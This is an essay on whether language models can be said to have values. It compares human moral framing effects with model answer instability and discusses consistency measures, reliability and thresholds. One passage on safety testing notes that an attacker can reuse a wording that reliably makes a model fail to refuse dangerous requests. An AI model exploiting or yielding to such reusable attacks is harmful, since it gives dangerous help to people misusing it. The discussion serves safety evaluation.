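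Whether a deviation matters also depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. We might say she believes it if we want to know how she will do on a test of dates, but not if we want to know whether she understands the history. Similarly, a model might count as favoring euthanasia for someone who wants to predict its survey answers, but not for a hospital considering it as an adviser.

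The stereotypes Schwitzgebel has in mind include conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, which language models may not have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that on his view an AI system with no experiences could still be a borderline believer if its behavior and reasoning fit the stereotype. The definition of values used here sets this problem aside by counting only choices and reasoning.

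Schwitzgebel limits which erratic answers can count as an in-between case. He says that the stereotypes would have little purpose if most people's dispositions were as mixed as Geraldine's, and that deviations with no recognizable pattern would, in the extreme, amount to insanity. Geraldine's responses do form a pattern, since she denies what is painful to admit. The answers of a model that change with the task also form one. But a model whose answers change unpredictably with each rewording is a much weaker candidate for having any value, even a partial one.

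### How steady people's values are

If people have values, any threshold of consistency that people fail is too high. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers, who should be unusually steady on moral questions. In their Switch dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. People who saw Push first tended to condemn both actions, while people who saw Switch first usually accepted diverting the boxcar and condemned only the push. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people.

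The order of the cases also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. Many philosophers explain the difference between the two cases with the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. In the 2012 blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

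The two researchers ran a larger study in 2015, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other fields. They added a case called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops a person in front of the boxcar. They also asked participants to choose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, 800 people are expected to die of a disease. A safe program would save 200 of them, while a risky one would have a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die.

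| Judgment | Who made it | In one version | In the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally good or bad | All participants | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Drop and Switch are equally good or bad | All participants | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| The two boxcar cases are equally good or bad | Professors specializing in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
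| The risky program is better | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't make the effects smaller. The effects were also no smaller among participants who were experts on these problems, or among those who said they'd had a stable opinion about them before the study. Forty percent of the philosophers said they'd had such an opinion about the boxcar cases and the doctrine.

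Each participant saw only one order, so the study can't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism of earlier framing research in general in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and they tested the same people under different framings instead. If the groups were alike, between 47% (79 − 32) and 89% of the philosophers would have chosen a different disaster program under the other wording. A tester can give the same language model both versions and observe directly whether its answer changes.

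Other findings suggest that people are steadier than these figures imply. The philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect hardly depended on order in 2015 (59% and 62%), although few of them took the test under the original conditions. Order also affected judgments of Push much less than judgments of Switch. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, Push averaged 5.5 in one order and 5.2 in the other, while Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing seldom changes which moral intuitions people have, we should still consider how it changes the strength of those intuitions.

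Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, writes that psychologists used to treat both framing and priming effects as evidence that people's judgments are radically unstable. Framing effects, such as the one in the disaster problem, have held up, but priming effects, in which a barely noticed cue supposedly sways a later judgment, have not. A fair comparison between people and models should therefore rely only on effects that researchers have replicated in people.

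All of these are verdicts on particular cases, and people's general values may be steadier. In the long-term studies that Kovač and colleagues used as a human benchmark, young adults' scores on Schwartz's values correlated at 0.66 over eight years. If the scores follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one who scored higher on a value at first would still score higher eight years later about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Some reversals come from measurement error and others from real change. The correlation doesn't reflect changes that everyone shares, such as all young adults coming to care less about excitement by the same amount.

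So human values last for years, but imperfectly. The comparison with models is still uneven, because people have new experiences over eight years that can change their minds, whereas a model's weights stay the same between conversations. New experiences therefore can't explain why a model gives different answers on the same afternoon. Retesting people a few hours later would be a closer match.

### The parity argument

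These results support an argument for treating models and people alike:

1. People's moral answers change with order and wording, even when those people are experts who say that their opinions are settled.
2. People nevertheless have values.
3. So such changes alone don't show that a respondent has no values.
4. The same rule should apply to language models.

The argument removes one reason for denying that models have values, but gives no reason to think that they have any. It also applies only when models are no more inconsistent than people. Moore and colleagues found large models about as consistent as their human participants on controversial topics, which supports the argument, but some models change their survey answers because of typos that people would ignore.

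One reply is that people and models are inconsistent for different reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that their participants were partly trying to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned the push remembers doing so, sees the similarity, and condemns the switch to match. If so, the effect of order depends on memory and on a concern for treating like cases alike. A model that picks whichever option comes first when asked only one question shows neither that kind of memory nor that concern.

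A second reply is that people can be held to what they have said. If a politician supports legal euthanasia in one town and opposes it in the next, reporters will notice, and the politician will have to explain the difference or choose a position. Schwitzgebel describes a milder pressure in everyday life. If someone loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others for no apparent reason, we want to know whether she "really" likes it, and our expectations push people toward consistency. Users can confront a model too, but its concessions usually don't carry over to later conversations.

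That difference depends on how developers build the system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents that consist of a language model plus a file of memories, goals and plans written in ordinary language. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they wanted and included their suggestions in its plans. Another agent could hold it to an earlier promise, because its file would record the promise. But if the agent's goals come from the file, the same model with a different file would have different goals, so the goals belong to the whole agent and not to the model alone.

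The replies also overstate how well people correct themselves. The philosophers knew the problems, had time to reflect, and were still as inconsistent as everyone else. Schwitzgebel interpreted the earlier results as showing that philosophers are skilled at choosing principles to justify judgments they have already made. The failure to replicate the effect on principles weakens that interpretation, but even if it is right, consistency achieved by inventing a justification would be poor evidence of a steady value.

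Holding people and models to the same standard can also lead us to attribute less to people. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but tends to act as though they weren't. He concludes that it isn't quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. On some questions, then, it may be fair to conclude that neither a person nor a model has a settled value, much as Converse concluded about many voters.

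### One set of answers, several scores

Even if everyone agreed that models should be as consistent as people, they would still have to choose a measure. Suppose a model answers the euthanasia question 100 times and says "yes" 80 times. The share of answers that agree with the most common one is 80%. But if we pick two answers at random, they match only when both are "yes" or both are "no", which has a probability of

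0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Two coin tosses match half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. They take the amount by which the agreement exceeds chance and divide it by the most that it could have:

(0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

The model scores well on the first measure and poorly on the last for the same behavior. A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore be much harder to meet on some measures than on others.

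| Measure | Score when 80 of 100 answers are "yes" | Share of "yes" needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common answer | 0.80 | 70% |
| Chance that two random answers match | 0.68 | 82% |
| The same, corrected for coin-toss agreement | 0.36 | 92% |

Correcting for chance requires a choice about how to define it. Some versions of the correction use how often each answer occurs in the data instead of a coin toss. Since this model says "yes" 80% of the time, two independent answers would match 68% of the time by chance, and its corrected score would be zero. Zero is the correct result here because this version measures whether knowing which question a model received helps to predict its answer, which is impossible with only one question. The same version would give a positive score on a set of questions where the model usually says "yes" to some and "no" to others.

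Under an even stricter standard, like the one Du and colleagues used, any disagreement counts as inconsistency, and this model would be inconsistent in about 89% of ten-run tests. Sampling error also makes results near any cutoff uncertain. With 80 "yes" answers out of 100, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so we can't tell whether it would pass a 75% cutoff.

### Why reliability depends on the comparison

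Psychologists often ask a test to have a reliability of at least 0.7 before they use it to compare people. Reliability compares real differences with error:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

One model's steadiness can't determine the result, because the real variance is a property of the group. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100 on how much weight they give to personal freedom. The standard deviation of the group's real scores measures how much the models differ, and the typical error is how far a single model's score tends to move on a retest because of noise.

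| Group of models | Standard deviation of real scores | Typical error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady models that differ from one another | 10 | 3 | 100/109 = 0.92 |
| Steady models that are much alike | 3 | 3 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| Erratic models that differ greatly | 20 | 10 | 400/500 = 0.80 |

Only the second group fails the cutoff, although its models are just as steady as those in the first group and more than three times as steady as those in the third. With a typical error of 3 points, a test reaches a reliability of 0.7 only if the standard deviation of the models' real scores is at least 4.6. If developers all succeeded in training their models toward the same priorities, reliability would fall because the models had become similar.

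Low reliability means that the test can't rank these models, which matters to someone choosing between them, but each model may still have a stable value. The typical error is more useful for judging stability, because it describes how far one model's score moves, regardless of the other models' scores. The long-term correlations for human values have the same limitation. In a group of people with nearly identical values, small errors would change their order between tests, and the correlation would be low even if no one's values had changed.

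### Consistency without a value

High scores can mislead too. If the tester never changes the order of the options, a model that always picks option A gives the same answer all 100 times, and its chance-corrected agreement is 1. Once the tester balances the order, that score falls to zero.

Chalmers gives the simpler case of a thermostat set to 70 degrees, which he thinks plausibly has a goal in a loose sense that doesn't require a mind. It pursues its target more consistently than most people pursue anything, but few would say that it values warmth. Having a value means ranking some things above others across many choices, whereas the thermostat has only one target and never has to trade it off against anything else.

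### Thresholds for different purposes

How much consistency is enough also depends on how the attribution will be used. The least demanding use is to describe a tendency. If a model says "yes" to euthanasia in 65 of 100 runs, across careful rewordings and both option orders, we can say that it leans toward "yes". The plausible range for its true rate is about 55% to 74%, which excludes an even split. The other 35 runs don't refute the claim, just as a town can lean toward one party even though a third of its residents vote for the other.

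A forecaster needs to know both what a model answers and what its answers depend on. Suppose a model says "yes" in 80% of its uses. Someone who always predicts "yes" will be wrong one time in five. But if the model says "no" whenever it is writing news and "yes" otherwise, a forecaster who knows this rule and the task will never be wrong. The model would still fail a cutoff of 0.7 for matching answers, because two of its answers picked at random would match only 68% of the time. A forecaster's success rate should also be compared with a baseline. Predicting that a model will prefer saving lives to gaining money may be right 99% of the time, but nearly every model prefers that, so we learn little from the forecast about what distinguishes this one.

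Safety assurance requires much more consistency. A model that refuses to help with dangerous requests 99% of the time can still be expected to help with ten in every thousand, even though its record looks like a firm commitment. If failures are independent, its chance of refusing all thousand is about 0.004%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 trials without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

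Those calculations assume that failures occur at random and that the test resembles real use, but failures often cluster. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every wording of a request has a 1% chance of causing a failure, or that 1% of wordings cause one every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those wordings can reuse it, as in the attacks Millière described. A safety standard should therefore apply to the worst conditions a tester can find, not only to the average.

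A model can fail such a standard and still have the value in question. We would call a woman honest if she told the truth 99 times out of 100 when lying would have helped her, but we might not give her sole control of a bank vault. Similarly, a safety team should worry if a model takes a dangerous action in 1% of tests, even though that is far too rare for anyone to say that the model values danger. Safety testers mainly need to know how often and when a model fails, which they can measure without settling whether it has values.

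### A cutoff or a description

Some arguments for a fixed threshold hold despite these problems. If researchers set a threshold before a test, the result can show that they were wrong to attribute a value to the model, whereas if they report only degrees, they can describe almost any result as showing the value to some extent. Developers and regulators also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model. And if Cherniak is right, there is some level of consistency below which attributing a value to a model does not help predict what it will do.

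The argument for reporting degrees is that a single cutoff discards important information. A 70% cutoff puts models at 69% and 71% in different categories but groups a model at 71% with one at 100%. It also hides the conditions under which a model's answers change. The model that says "yes" 80% of the time might be reacting to the order of the options, or it might change its answer only when it writes news. These patterns call for different predictions and remedies, even though the overall score is the same. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have fully described such dispositions, asking whether the model really has the value adds nothing.

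In practice, though, no one can describe them fully. A list of results covers only the conditions that someone has tested. Someone who says that a model values patients' control over their own lives is also predicting its choices in cases that no tester has thought of. These predictions are a good reason to keep attributing values even when detailed measurements are available, but they also make the attributions easier to refute.

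At a minimum, a value attributed to a model should predict its new choices better than simpler explanations do, such as a preference for the first option or a habit of saying "yes", and better than a guess based on what models usually choose. This comparison is more useful than a universal percentage, which can't determine when an attribution is justified. A tester can set the competing explanations and the required margin in advance, which keeps the main advantage of a threshold, and then report how the prediction's success varies with wording, task and persona. If a model passes this test for patient control in medical cases but fails it for personal freedom in general, only the narrower attribution is justified.
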